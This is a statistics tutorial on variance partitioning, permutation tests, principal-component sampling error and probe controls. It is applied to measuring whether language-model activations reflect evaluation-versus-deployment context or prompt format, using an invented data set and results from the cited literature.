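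Legendre points out that the usual significance tests apply to the unique parts but not to the shared part, because no regression produces the shared part directly. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment* instead tests the shared part by recomputing the whole partition for 1,000 permutations of the data. But each permutation breaks the link between the responses and both sets of predictors, so a significant result doesn't show which set is responsible for the shared part.

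The shared part arises because the two labels overlap. Legendre and QCBS both warn against mistaking it for an interaction, which means that the effect of context depends on the format. Using a set that crossed context with format would remove the shared part but not an interaction. To measure an interaction, the researcher adds the product of the two scores to the joint regression as a third predictor.

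A unique share is also smaller than the concept's own effect. Let a be the vector by which the activations change when the context score rises by 1 and format stays the same, and let r be the correlation between the two labels. If both scores have variance 1 and their effects add up, then

unique share of context = ‖a‖²(1 − r²) / total variance.

The factor 1 − r² is the fraction of the variation in context that format does not predict. Here it is 0.64, so context would explain about 1.6% of the variance (1% / 0.64) if it varied independently of format. At a correlation of 0.95, the factor would be about 0.1, and even a large effect would have a small unique share. A unique share near zero is therefore good evidence against an effect only if the two labels differ on enough prompts. This is the main reason to choose inputs in which the two concepts are not correlated.

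The unique share also depends on which rival concepts are included in the regression. If every evaluation prompt came from one website and every deployment prompt from another, adding the website to the regression would reduce context's unique share to zero, whatever the model represents.

### Why the data cannot divide the shared part

Many researchers want a single figure for each concept, with the figures adding up to the 15% that the concepts explain together. The shared 5% then has to go to one concept or be split between them. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, explains why a regression cannot determine how to assign it. She draws two causal diagrams for a pair of correlated variables, one in which the first influences the second and one in which the second influences the first, and both lead to the same regression.

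The same 1,000 prompts and activations in the invented data set could have arisen in more than one way. People who write tests may have chosen multiple-choice questions because they were writing tests. Context then affects the activations partly through format, and there is a good case for attributing the shared variance to context. Alternatively, the researcher may have collected prompts by format, and most of the multiple-choice ones happened to come from tests. Context then has no influence on format, and there is a better case for attributing the shared variance to format.

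The data cannot show whether variance shared by context and format should count toward context, but the purpose of the test can settle this. If the claim is that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use by something other than their format, only the variance unique to context counts as evidence. If the claim is about how much real test prompts differ from real deployment prompts, for whatever reason, the shared variance counts too.

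### Conventions for dividing it

Statisticians have proposed many conventions for turning the parts into one figure per concept. The table applies the main ones to the invented data.

| Convention | Context | Format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (each concept alone) | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Partial (each concept added last) | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Sequential, context first | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Sequential, format first | 1% | 14% | 15% |
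| Average over orders | 3.5% | 11.5% | 15% |
| Weighted average over orders | 1.5% | 13.5% | 15% |

Marginal shares double-count the variance that correlated concepts have in common, while partial shares leave it out. Reporting both is a good solution because the gap between them shows how much each concept overlaps with the others. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both shares for each property of an image generator's prompt, such as the first shape or the spatial relationship.

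The name "partial R²" has two meanings. Some researchers, including Rane and colleagues, use it for the unique share, which is 1% for the concept "context". Legendre divides the unique share by the variance that the other concepts leave unexplained, which gives 1 / (1 + 85), or 1.2%. The two values can be much further apart. If the other concepts explain 90% of the variance and the target adds 5%, its partial R² is 5% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Qin and colleagues used the second definition, so their value of 0.937 for social scale means that it explained 94% of the variance left unexplained by the other concepts, not 94% of the total variance.

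Sequential shares add up correctly but depend on the order in which the concepts enter the regression. Context gets 6% if it enters first and 1% if it enters second. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, considers this dependence unacceptable except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order.

Averaging over all possible orders removes the dependence on order. Context gets (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5% and format gets (14 + 9) / 2 = 11.5%. With two concepts, this splits the shared part equally. Researchers have invented the method several times, under names including hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. It is also an application of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds to every possible subgroup. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) names a 2001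 paper by Lipovetsky and Conklin as an early explicit use of Shapley values in regression. The calculation requires the variance share for every subset of the concepts, and 30 concepts have over a billion subsets.

Splitting the shared variance equally gives credit to concepts that have no effect. If only format moved the activations, context would still explain about 5% by itself, all of it shared with format, and would get a Shapley share of 2.5%. Most of context's 3.5% could therefore arise even if context had no effect.

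The weighted average avoids this by giving more weight to orders in which the concepts with large unique shares come first. In the invented data, the order with context first gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so context's share is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5%. A concept that explains no variance beyond what the others explain gets a share of zero. Grömping argues that this can be wrong, since the concept may act entirely through the others, as context would if it affected the activations only by determining the format. In her simulations in the 2007 paper, the weighted shares usually varied more from sample to sample when the variables were positively correlated.

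In her 2015 review, Grömping concludes that none of these measures has a convincing theoretical basis, though some are useful for a rough assessment. Her example uses five variables to explain fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. Apart from the sequential method, which she set aside, all the measures ranked education first, but the amounts they assigned varied widely.

The ranking of the concepts is often enough for a test of dominance. With two concepts, marginal, partial and Shapley shares all treat the shared part equally, so format leads context by eight points on each measure. Format is the larger source however the researcher divides the shared 5%, since it leads by 9% to 6% even if context gets all of it. With three or more concepts, the marginal and partial rankings can disagree. Dominance analysis checks for this by testing whether one concept adds more than another regardless of which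 other concepts are already in the regression.

### Negative shared parts

The shared part is negative when two concepts explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. This can happen when correlated concepts push the activations in opposite directions. Suppose context and format correlate at 0.6 and each would contribute 10% of the variance if they varied independently, but their effects are exactly opposite. Most evaluation prompts are multiple-choice, so the effect of format cancels much of the effect of context, and each concept alone explains only 1.6%. Together they explain 8%, so each has a unique share of 6.4% and the shared part is −4.8%.

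A negative shared part can also come from an error in a label. Suppose a classifier scores how much each prompt resembles a test, but scores long prompts too high. The model represents resemblance to a test, which accounts for 10% of the variance, and does not represent length. If half the variation in the scores comes from length, the scores alone explain 5% and length alone explains nothing. A regression on both uses length to correct the error in the scores, so it explains the full 10%. Length then has a unique share of 5% even though it has no effect on the activations.

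Statisticians call these suppression effects. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), which compares neural networks with brain activity, warns that they probably inflate its estimates of unique variance. The same risk applies to any partition of this kind. A unique share larger than the concept's marginal share is a sign of suppression, and the researcher should find the cause before interpreting that share. Legendre's advice to read negative values as zero is sensible for small values due to chance, but it would hide both patterns described here.

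### ICON

Variance partitioning becomes unwieldy with dozens of correlated concepts. Rane and colleagues designed ICON for this case and introduced it in August 2026. It is meant to find shortcuts, which are cues that help a network predict the right answer in its training data but are unrelated to the task, such as a ruler in photographs of skin cancer.

The researcher first standardizes every concept and every entry of the activation vectors, so the shares of variance apply to the standardized scale. The list of concepts includes the outcome, the label that the network learned to predict, so that variance can be assigned to the outcome as well as to the concepts that correlate with it.

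ICON next uses partial least squares to find two weighted sums, one of the activation entries and one of the concepts, with the largest covariance. Each set of weights has length 1. Unlike PCA, which picks the direction with the most variance regardless of its source, partial least squares favours directions that both vary widely and correlate with the concepts. ICON then subtracts from the activations whatever the activation sum predicts, and from the concepts whatever the concept sum predicts, and searches the remainders for another pair. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and concepts.

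The subtraction makes the activation sums from different pairs uncorrelated, so the variance they account for can be added without double counting. ICON regresses each activation sum on all the concepts to find the fraction of its variance that they explain. It then multiplies this fraction by the sum's share of the total variance to get the explained share for that pair. The unexplained share is what remains of the total variance after subtracting the explained shares of all the pairs.

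The concepts in a pair can still correlate with each other, so the last step needs a convention for dividing the variance they share. ICON adds the concepts to the regression one at a time, in descending order of their squared weights in the pair. Each concept is credited only with the variance it explains beyond the concepts already added, so the first concept gets credit for all the explained variance it shares with the others. A concept's importance is its total credit over all the pairs, and the importances and the unexplained share add up to 100%.

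Applying the same rule to the joint regression in the invented data set would put format first and give it 14% of the variance, leaving 1% for context. ICON applies the rule to each pair separately, so its figures could differ somewhat.

### How well ICON works

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance. A program drew simple shapes with 16 adjustable attributes, and 90 small networks learned to classify the images. By construction, only 15 of the 100 labelled concepts affected the images, but 60 of the other 85 correlated with one of those 15. A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept in the program.

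A method's error was the fraction of the total credit that it gave to the wrong concepts. With 500 images and 30 concepts, ICON's error was 0.34 at one inner layer and 0.22 at the next. The best of the seven other methods was marginal shares at the first of these layers, with an error of 0.52, and partial shares at the second, with an error of 0.39. At the output, which is a single number, partial shares did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

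The methods differed mainly in how much credit they gave to concepts with no effect. As the correlation between these concepts and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit they got from marginal shares grew by a factor of 8 to 16, while the credit they got from ICON grew by a factor of at most 1.2. The credit from partial shares did not grow with the correlation, but even at zero correlation it was 3 to 7 times as large as ICON's.

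This last result looks like chance fit. Rane and colleagues mention no adjustment to the partial shares, and 30 meaningless predictors would explain about 6% of the variance across 500 inputs. With about 5,000 images, partial shares also became as accurate as ICON at the second inner layer. ICON therefore improves on the plain unique share mostly in small data sets. This matters in medicine, where labels are scarce, but less to someone who can label thousands of prompts.

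The second test used networks that classified photographs of skin conditions. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, inserting an artificial microscope lens into a different proportion of the melanoma images for each, from 0% to 90%. They then examined all ten with the same test images. At the output, the lens's share of the credit given to named concepts rose from about 0% to 43%. In the network trained without the lens, the lens received less than 1% of the credit in the last two layers, even when it correlated at 0.94 with melanoma in the test images. A linear probe's score for the lens rose to 12% of the total for all concepts.

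The third test, which had no known answer, used a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults. The network's accuracy was 60.0%, where chance is 50%. According to ICON, sex explained more of the variance in the output than any other concept, and binge drinking explained essentially none once sex was accounted for. Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%.

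This supports ICON's result, since two-thirds of the accuracy above chance disappeared. The remaining 3.3 points suggest that the scans also contain a weak signal that does not depend on sex. The result for drinking also depends less on convention than most of ICON's figures, because a concept that adds nothing after sex has almost no unique share. Another network, trained to estimate people's age from brain scans, gave similar results. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to other concepts, while a probe gave high scores to employment status and sex. Further tests found no evidence that the network used either beyond its connection with age.

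### When the strongest concept takes too much

These experiments are good evidence that ICON ignores concepts that merely correlate with a real cause, but much weaker evidence about how it treats two correlated concepts that both have an effect. In the simulation, the concepts that influenced the images varied independently, so assigning the shared variance to the strongest concept was usually correct by design. The skin-cancer tests with artefacts that a network had never seen have the same limitation.

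In an invented example of what can go wrong, two concepts correlate at 0.9 and move the activations at right angles to each other. If they varied independently, the first would explain 10% of the variance and the second 8%. The last two columns give the results for the case where the second concept has no effect.

| Rule | First, both have effects | Second, both have effects | First, only it has an effect | Second, only first has an effect |
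|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share if they varied independently | 10% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Strongest first | 16.5% | 1.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over orders | 9.2% | 8.8% | 6% | 4% |

Giving the shared part to the strongest concept is exactly right when the other concept has no effect, but it gives the second concept very little credit when both have effects. Averaging over orders is nearly right when both have effects, but badly wrong when only one does. The strongest-first rule is also unstable. If the second concept's own contribution rose from 8% to 12%, that concept would become the stronger one, and the first concept's credit would drop from 16.5% to about 2% even though its effect had not changed. Grömping objected to data-driven orders for this reason in 2007, calling the allocations they can produce "quite arbitrary".

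The unique shares are more informative here, at 1.9% and 1.5% when both concepts have effects and 1.9% and 0% when only the first does. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a convention chosen to reduce false positives, and it suits a first search through a long list of concepts. A researcher who claims that one concept dominates another should also report the unique and shared parts for the leading candidates.

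Rane and colleagues tested ICON only on networks that process images. Using it on a language model would require deciding what counts as the outcome, since a model that predicts the next token has no single label to add to the list.

### What the unexplained share contains

The unexplained share is the variance that a list of concepts does not account for. In the skin-cancer networks, it was about 80% or more at every hidden layer Rane and colleagues examined, even though their list contained nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. At the output, it fell to about 55% in the network trained without the lens and 42% in one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images. The lens's 43% share of the credit, which came from the network trained on the most lens images, is a share of only the explained variance.

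ICON assumes linear effects, so some of the unexplained variance may come from listed concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, including concepts with low importance.

If an unlisted concept correlates with a listed one, their overlap counts toward the explained share and is attributed to the listed concept. In the brain-scan study, for example, sex could be a proxy for an unlisted property that differs between men and women. The drop in accuracy after balancing the data by sex does not rule out this possibility, because balancing would also weaken that property's correlation with drinking.

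In the invented data set, context and format explain 15% of the total variance, while the first principal component accounts for 22%. At least 7 of that component's 22 percentage points must therefore come from something else, even if everything the two labels explain lies along it. To look for a third concept, the researcher can subtract what context and format predict, read the prompts at both ends of the axis with the most remaining variance, label whatever seems to distinguish them, and repeat the partition on new prompts.

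## Testing against chance when dimensions outnumber examples

A significance test shows whether a concept's share of the variance is larger than chance would produce, but not whether the share is large. With 1,000 prompts split evenly between two labels, a share of 0.4% is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a share that large less than one time in 20. With 100,000 prompts, even 0.004% is significant. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a concept dominates.

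### The permutation test

The simplest way to find the share expected by chance is to break the link between the labels and the activations, then measure the share again.

1. Calculate the concept's variance share with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, leaving the activation vectors as they are.
3. Calculate the share with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The resulting shares form the null distribution.
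5. Count the shares that are at least as large as the real one, including the real one itself, and divide by the total number of shares. The result is the P-value.

Anderson (2001) developed this test for ecology in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*, and ecologists now call it PERMANOVA. For a concept with k values, her statistic is

pseudo-F = [share / (k − 1)] / [(1 − share) / (n − k)].

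The pseudo-F rises whenever the share rises, so both give the same P-value. In the invented data set, context's 6% share gives a pseudo-F of 0.06 / (0.94 / 998), or about 64. Anderson advises at least 1,000 shuffles for a test at the 5% level and 5,000 for one at the 1% level.

Two of her examples show why a P-value is a poor measure of effect size. In one, she compared the organisms that settled on 60 surfaces with different exposure to grazing snails. Exposure explained 56% of the variation. In the other, distance from the seafloor explained 31% of the variation among 24 plates. Both P-values were 0.0002, the lowest possible with 4,999 shuffles, because no shuffle matched the real result.

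The test assumes that, if the concept had no effect, any prompt could equally well have had any label. Anderson warns that the test can also detect a difference in how widely the groups spread, even when their averages are the same. A significant result could therefore be partly due to deployment prompts being more varied than evaluation prompts.

Shuffling context labels freely also breaks their link with format, so the result applies to context's whole 6%, including the part it shares with format. To test the unique share, the researcher can shuffle context labels only among prompts with the same format. In the invented data set, labels shuffled this way would add about 0.09% on average to what format explains. The real labels add 1%, which chance would very rarely produce. This is good evidence that context explains some variation that format does not, but the amount is small.

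If the researcher picked the best of several layers or token positions, each shuffle has to repeat that choice. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer and position and keeps the largest share. The researcher then compares the largest share from the real labels with those from the shuffles.

### How much chance shares vary

When labels are shuffled, context's average share is 0.1% regardless of the number of entries, but the spread around this average depends on how the variance is distributed. In *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) derive the full null distribution for independent entries with equal variance and show that it narrows as the number of entries grows.

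Entries of real activation vectors are correlated, so the number of entries is the wrong number to use. A concept's share is an average of the fractions it explains of each principal component, weighted by the components' variances. For shuffled context labels, each fraction averages 0.1% and has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. When thousands of components have equal weight, these fluctuations mostly cancel. When one component has nearly all the weight, there is nothing to cancel its fluctuations. For a two-valued label,

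standard deviation ≈ √(2/m) / (n − 1), where m = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

The quantity m is an effective number of axes. It equals d when all the components have the same variance and is close to 1 when a single component accounts for almost all of the variance.

| Distribution of variance (n = 1,000, d = 4,096) | Effective axes m | Average chance share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all axes | 4,096 | 0.10% | 0.002% |
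| 22% on one axis, the rest spread evenly | 21 | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Nearly all on one axis | 1 | 0.10% | 0.14% |

A share of 0.25% would be almost 70 standard deviations above average in the first row, but unremarkable in the last. The permutation test accounts for this difference because it shuffles the labels and leaves the activation vectors intact, including the correlations between their entries. In the invented data set, no axis holds more than 22% of the variance, so the standard deviation is between 0.03% and 0.07%, and context's 6% is far above what chance would produce.

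The cosine with the first component is much easier to match by chance. With the variance distributed as in the second row, about four in ten random labellings would give a cosine of at least 0.4, the value for context in the invented data set. The fraction of the first component that context explains is better evidence of a link, because it is 4.4%, compared with a chance average of 0.1%.

### Prompts that share a template

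Prompts written from one template resemble each other, so shuffling their labels one by one makes the null distribution too narrow. Suppose 1,000 prompts came from 20 templates of 50 prompts each, and every template contained only evaluation prompts or only deployment prompts. If the templates explained 60% of the variance, labels assigned at random to whole templates would explain 3.2% on average (0.60 / 19). Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would put the average at 0.1%. A context share of 3% would then look 30 times as large as chance, even though it was slightly below the average for labels assigned to whole templates.

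The remedy is to shuffle the labels between templates, so that all 50 prompts from a template get the same new label. If each template contains both evaluation and deployment prompts, the researcher should instead shuffle labels within each template.

Manage and colleagues tested both schemes on 250 stool samples from people who each gave several over about a year. They assigned meaningless labels and counted how often each scheme found a significant effect at the 5% level.

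| Meaningless label | Shuffling samples freely | Shuffling in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all of a person's samples | 73.8% | 5.4% (between people) |
| Varies between a person's samples | 30.4% | 4.2% (within people) |

Adding the person to the regression after the label raised the false positive rate to 100% for labels that were constant within a person and to 99.6% for labels that varied.

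Block shuffling also gives a better correction for chance fit. Manage and colleagues subtract the average share across the shuffles from the real share. In the example with 20 templates, this would remove 3.2 percentage points, while the usual formula would remove about 0.1.

The number of templates limits how strong the evidence can be. With three evaluation templates and three deployment templates, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels leaves the share unchanged, so at least two of the 20 match the real result and the P-value can't be below 0.1. Writing more prompts from the same six templates would not lower this minimum.

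### Comparing a probe's scores with random probes

Sometimes the inputs of interest have no labels. A researcher might train a probe on labelled evaluation and deployment prompts, use it to score unlabelled conversations, and measure how much of the variance in the conversations' activations the scores explain. Comparing the result with that from shuffled scores would be too easy a test. A probe computes its scores from the activations, so even a meaningless probe's scores will explain some of the variance.

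Palaeoecologists have the same problem. They fit a model, called a transfer function, that predicts an environmental variable from the species living at modern sites, then apply it to fossils to reconstruct past conditions. A transfer function always produces a reconstruction, even if the variable had little effect on the fossil species. The Bjerknes Centre, the research institute where Richard Telford and John Birks worked, says the difficulty of assessing reconstructions may have allowed weak or wrong ones to be published.

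In a test Telford and Birks proposed in 2011, the researcher first measures how much of the variance in the fossil data the reconstruction explains. They train new transfer functions on the same modern species data, with random numbers in place of the environmental variable, and apply each to the fossils. They typically repeat this 999 times. The reconstruction passes if it explains more variance than 95% of the random reconstructions.

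For a probe, the labelled prompts take the place of the modern sites and the unlabelled conversations take the place of the fossils. The researcher trains the random probes on the same activations and by the same method as the real one, but with random labels. (Random labels also have a separate use in judging a probe's accuracy.)

The random probes can be very hard to beat. Suppose the first component holds 22% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over the other 4,095. Shuffled scores would explain 0.1% on average, and scores along a random direction about 4%. A probe that uses the difference between two group averages would usually explain close to 22% even with random labels, because that difference leans strongly towards the first component. No linear score can explain more than 22%, so hardly any real concept could pass. Telford and Birks recognized a similar weakness, listing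 a low effective number of species among the possible causes of false negatives. The test would be more informative on a scale where no single axis holds so much of the variance.

Payne, Babeshko and colleagues (2016), in *Significance testing testate amoeba water table reconstructions*, applied the test to 30 published and unpublished records from peatlands. Testate amoebae are single-celled organisms whose shells survive in peat, and researchers use them to estimate past water table depth. Only 5 of the 30 reconstructions passed. The P-values did not correlate significantly with how accurately the transfer functions predicted the water table at modern sites, but they correlated strongly (−0.89) with the share of fossil variance that the reconstruction explained.

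Payne and colleagues, who included Telford, disagreed among themselves about what the failures meant. Telford and Birks had written in 2011 that reconstructions that fail have "limited credibility", which would cast doubt on much of the published work. Others thought the test might be too pessimistic, since reconstructions from other organisms often fail too. They also gave other reasons to trust reconstructions from amoebae. The water table affects the thickness of the water films in which amoebae move and feed, and several studies had checked reconstructions against independent data with acceptable results. Payne and colleagues concluded that a failure is cause for concern but does not prove a reconstruction wrong.

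This dispute is about whether a reconstruction is accurate, not whether the variable dominates. An accurate probe would fail this test if its concept explained only a small share of the variance. So failure is weak evidence that the probe is wrong, but it does mean the probe's scores can't support a claim of dominance. Passing doesn't establish dominance, because the scores only have to explain more variance than random scores do.

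The choice of model also affects the outcome. For one Newfoundland bog, the original transfer function gave a P-value of 0.83, while a later one with a larger training set gave a significant result. Payne and colleagues note that the later study tried several models, and that its result would probably not have been significant after correcting for this. A researcher who tries several probes should apply the same selection to the random ones.

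### Sampling error in the principal components

Having too few inputs distorts the principal components as well as the shares. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) cites three effects that Johnstone and Paul named. Eigenvalue spreading means the components' variances differ in a sample even if the true variances are equal. Eigenvalue bias makes the largest variances too large. Eigenvector inconsistency means the leading axis can stay misaligned with the true one even as the sample grows, if the number of dimensions grows in proportion.

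A simple model shows the size of these effects. The noise has variance 1 in every direction, and one direction has an extra variance ℓ, so its true variance is 1 + ℓ. With d = 4,096 entries and n = 1,000 prompts, the ratio γ = d/n is about 4.1. Even if there is no special direction (ℓ = 0), the first component of the sample has a variance of about (1 + √γ)², or 9.1.

PCA can find the special direction only if ℓ > √γ, a threshold known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it. Below the threshold, the first component is essentially unrelated to the true axis. Above it, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limits for large samples as

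squared cosine with the true axis = (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ),

variance of the first component = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

The table shows the results for ℓ = 5 and d = 4,096, where the true variance along the axis is 6.

| Prompts | γ | Squared cosine with the true axis | Variance of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.0 | 0 | 54.8 |
| 200 | 20.5 | 0.04 | 30.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.46 | 10.9 |
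| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 6.5 |

With 1,000 prompts, the first component is about 47 degrees from the true axis and has almost twice the true variance. The limit of 0.46 is the squared cosine of that angle. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* calls the same limit the cosine, which would put the angle at 63 degrees.

The axis in this example is hard to find because it holds only 0.15% of the total variance. If it held 22% and the rest were spread evenly, as in the earlier example, the squared cosine would be above 0.99 with the same 1,000 prompts. Sampling error is therefore a serious problem for small components but not for a very large leading axis. The formulas assume equal noise in every direction, which real activations don't have. *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (2026) shows that the misalignment persists in a model with unequal noise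 and gives a way to estimate it from the data.

### Checking the axes and the ranking of concepts

Split-half agreement is a direct check on an axis. The researcher randomly divides the prompts into two halves, keeping all prompts from the same template together, runs PCA on each half, and calculates the cosine between the two first components. In the model above, this cosine is about equal to the squared cosine between either half's component and the true axis. With ℓ = 5 and 500 prompts per half, each component would have a cosine of 0.5 with the true axis, so the cosine between the two components would be about 0.25. A low value therefore somewhat exaggerates the error, particularly since the full set gives a better estimate than either half.

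Two components with similar variances can swap places or mix between the halves. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) shows that PCA may be unable to separate such axes even when it can recover the space they span. In that case, the researcher should compare the planes formed by the first two components. High agreement rules out sampling error as the main explanation for an axis. It does not rule out a confound or an outlier entry, because either would appear in both halves.

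Parallel analysis tests whether a component reflects correlations between entries. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the method as shuffling each column of the data separately, which destroys the correlations but preserves every entry's variance. The researcher then runs PCA on the shuffled data and repeats both steps, by default 19 times. The first component counts as real if it is larger than the first component of every shuffled set. The researcher then compares the second component with the shuffled second components in the same way, and continues until a component fails.

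In *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, Dobriban (2017) proves that parallel analysis reliably selects large components in certain models but misses smaller ones. A very large component can hide others because shuffling preserves the variance it adds to each entry, which raises the threshold the others must exceed. Parallel analysis would also reject a component that consists of a single outlier entry, since shuffling doesn't change that entry's variance. This is useful in a test of dominance, where such a component could otherwise be mistaken for a concept.

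To claim that one concept explains more variance than another, the researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference between their shares. Testing each share against zero is not enough. To get the interval by bootstrapping, the researcher draws 1,000 prompts from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each prompt keeps its activation vector and all its labels. The researcher calculates the difference between the two shares in this sample, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

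In the invented data set, format leads context by 8 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval of 6.5 to 9.5 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts the researcher collected. If the prompts came from a few templates, the researcher would have to resample whole templates instead of single prompts, and the interval could be much wider.

Separate intervals for the two shares can be misleading because they may overlap even when the difference is clearly above zero. Repeated prompts in each bootstrap sample also increase the fit that arises by chance. This raises the share of a topic label with 20 values by up to about 1.9 percentage points, so the researcher should check that the average bootstrap difference is close to the original difference.

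### Smooth components in sequential data

Activations that form a sequence, such as those for successive tokens in a text or successive checkpoints in training, can have large principal components that don't reflect any concept. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved this for a random walk, in which every point equals the previous one plus a random step. For long walks in many dimensions, component k accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first accounts for about 61% and the second for about 15%.

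Each component traces a cosine wave over time, with more cycles for later components. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth Lissajous curve, which is easy to mistake for a meaningful path. A label can fit such data very well by accident. A label that separates the first half of a random walk from the second half, for example, explains half of the total variance on average. A test that shuffles the time points freely would make this fit look highly significant.

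Independent variables can have the same effect. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 unrelated time series, some of which drifted. With 100 observations of each, the first three components appeared to account for 38% of the variance, a result the paper calls "entirely spurious". *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showing that wave-shaped components also arise without drift, from signals that are smooth or shifted in time.

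But wave-shaped components can also come from a real concept. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studied words for points on a scale, such as years. How often two years appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues proved that word representations learned from such statistics vary as waves along the principal components, and they found the same pattern in large language models. The year is then a single concept spread over several components, so a researcher who named each component separately would count it several times.

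The shape of a component therefore can't show whether it is meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found a Lissajous-like pattern in the training of small transformers, but treated it as meaningful only because a separate measure, the models' error on unfamiliar inputs, showed the same trend.

The researcher can avoid most of the problem by using one token from each text. If the claim concerns how activations change along a text, the researcher can instead exchange whole sequences of labels between texts of the same length. This keeps the labels and activations equally smooth but breaks the link between each text's labels and its activations. If the labels mostly depend on position in the text, the exchanged sequences will explain nearly as much variance as the real ones.

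## Checking a probe or score that stands in for the concept

Computing the variance share requires a label or score for every input. Often a researcher has only a probe's output, a proxy score that stands in for the concept. A claim that evaluation awareness dominates a set of conversations then depends on that score. Other claims are about the score itself, such as the claim that larger models score higher on evaluation awareness. In both cases the researcher has to check that the probe's score tracks the concept, and then find out what makes the score vary.

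### Why a perfect fit is no evidence

A linear probe on 4,096 activation entries has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and a constant). Fitting it to output +1 or −1 for each of 1,000 prompts means solving 1,000 linear equations. Because there are more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any labels, unless some activation vectors are exact linear combinations of others. The probe can therefore separate the prompts perfectly by context, but also by labels assigned with coin flips.

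Adding enough prompts removes this freedom. By a classical counting theorem, the probe can separate half of all possible labellings when there are twice as many prompts as adjustable numbers, which here means 8,194 prompts, and almost none when there are 10,000.

Accuracy therefore has to be measured on held-out prompts, which the probe was not trained on. A probe trained on coin-flip labels gets about 50% of these right. With 200 held-out prompts, its accuracy would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases.

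Held-out testing can also make a concept look absent when the training set is too small, so a low score is informative only if adding examples no longer raises it. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained probes on vectors with 5,376 entries and included controls to check that the method was sensitive enough. On one control, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. *RAPTOR* (2026) found that the ratio of examples to entries accounted for most of the change in held-out accuracy as the training set grew.

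### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out testing catches a probe that has memorized individual inputs, but not one that has memorized something the training and test sets share. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the early language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by identifying each word and recalling its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

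| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to limit such probes, but it did not reliably help.

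For prompts, the equivalent control gives each template a random label. If a probe recovers these labels in new prompts from the same templates with 95% accuracy, 97% accuracy on context is weak evidence that the probe detects context. Holding out whole templates prevents the probe from scoring well by memorizing them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held out entire types of scenario and added a control classifier that received only short character sequences from the text.

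A classifier that uses only the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from surface wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with two such classifiers at identifying which capabilities a query required, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for the classifiers. This is fair evidence that the activations contain information those classifiers could not extract from the text.

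Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe, so it is better for choosing a probe than for ranking layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that random labels have no counterpart in the representation and accuracy on them is due entirely to the probe. The representation includes word identity, which a probe can use to learn the labels and which may be easier to read from some layers than from others. Hewitt and Liang suggest this explains why a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

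### Description length

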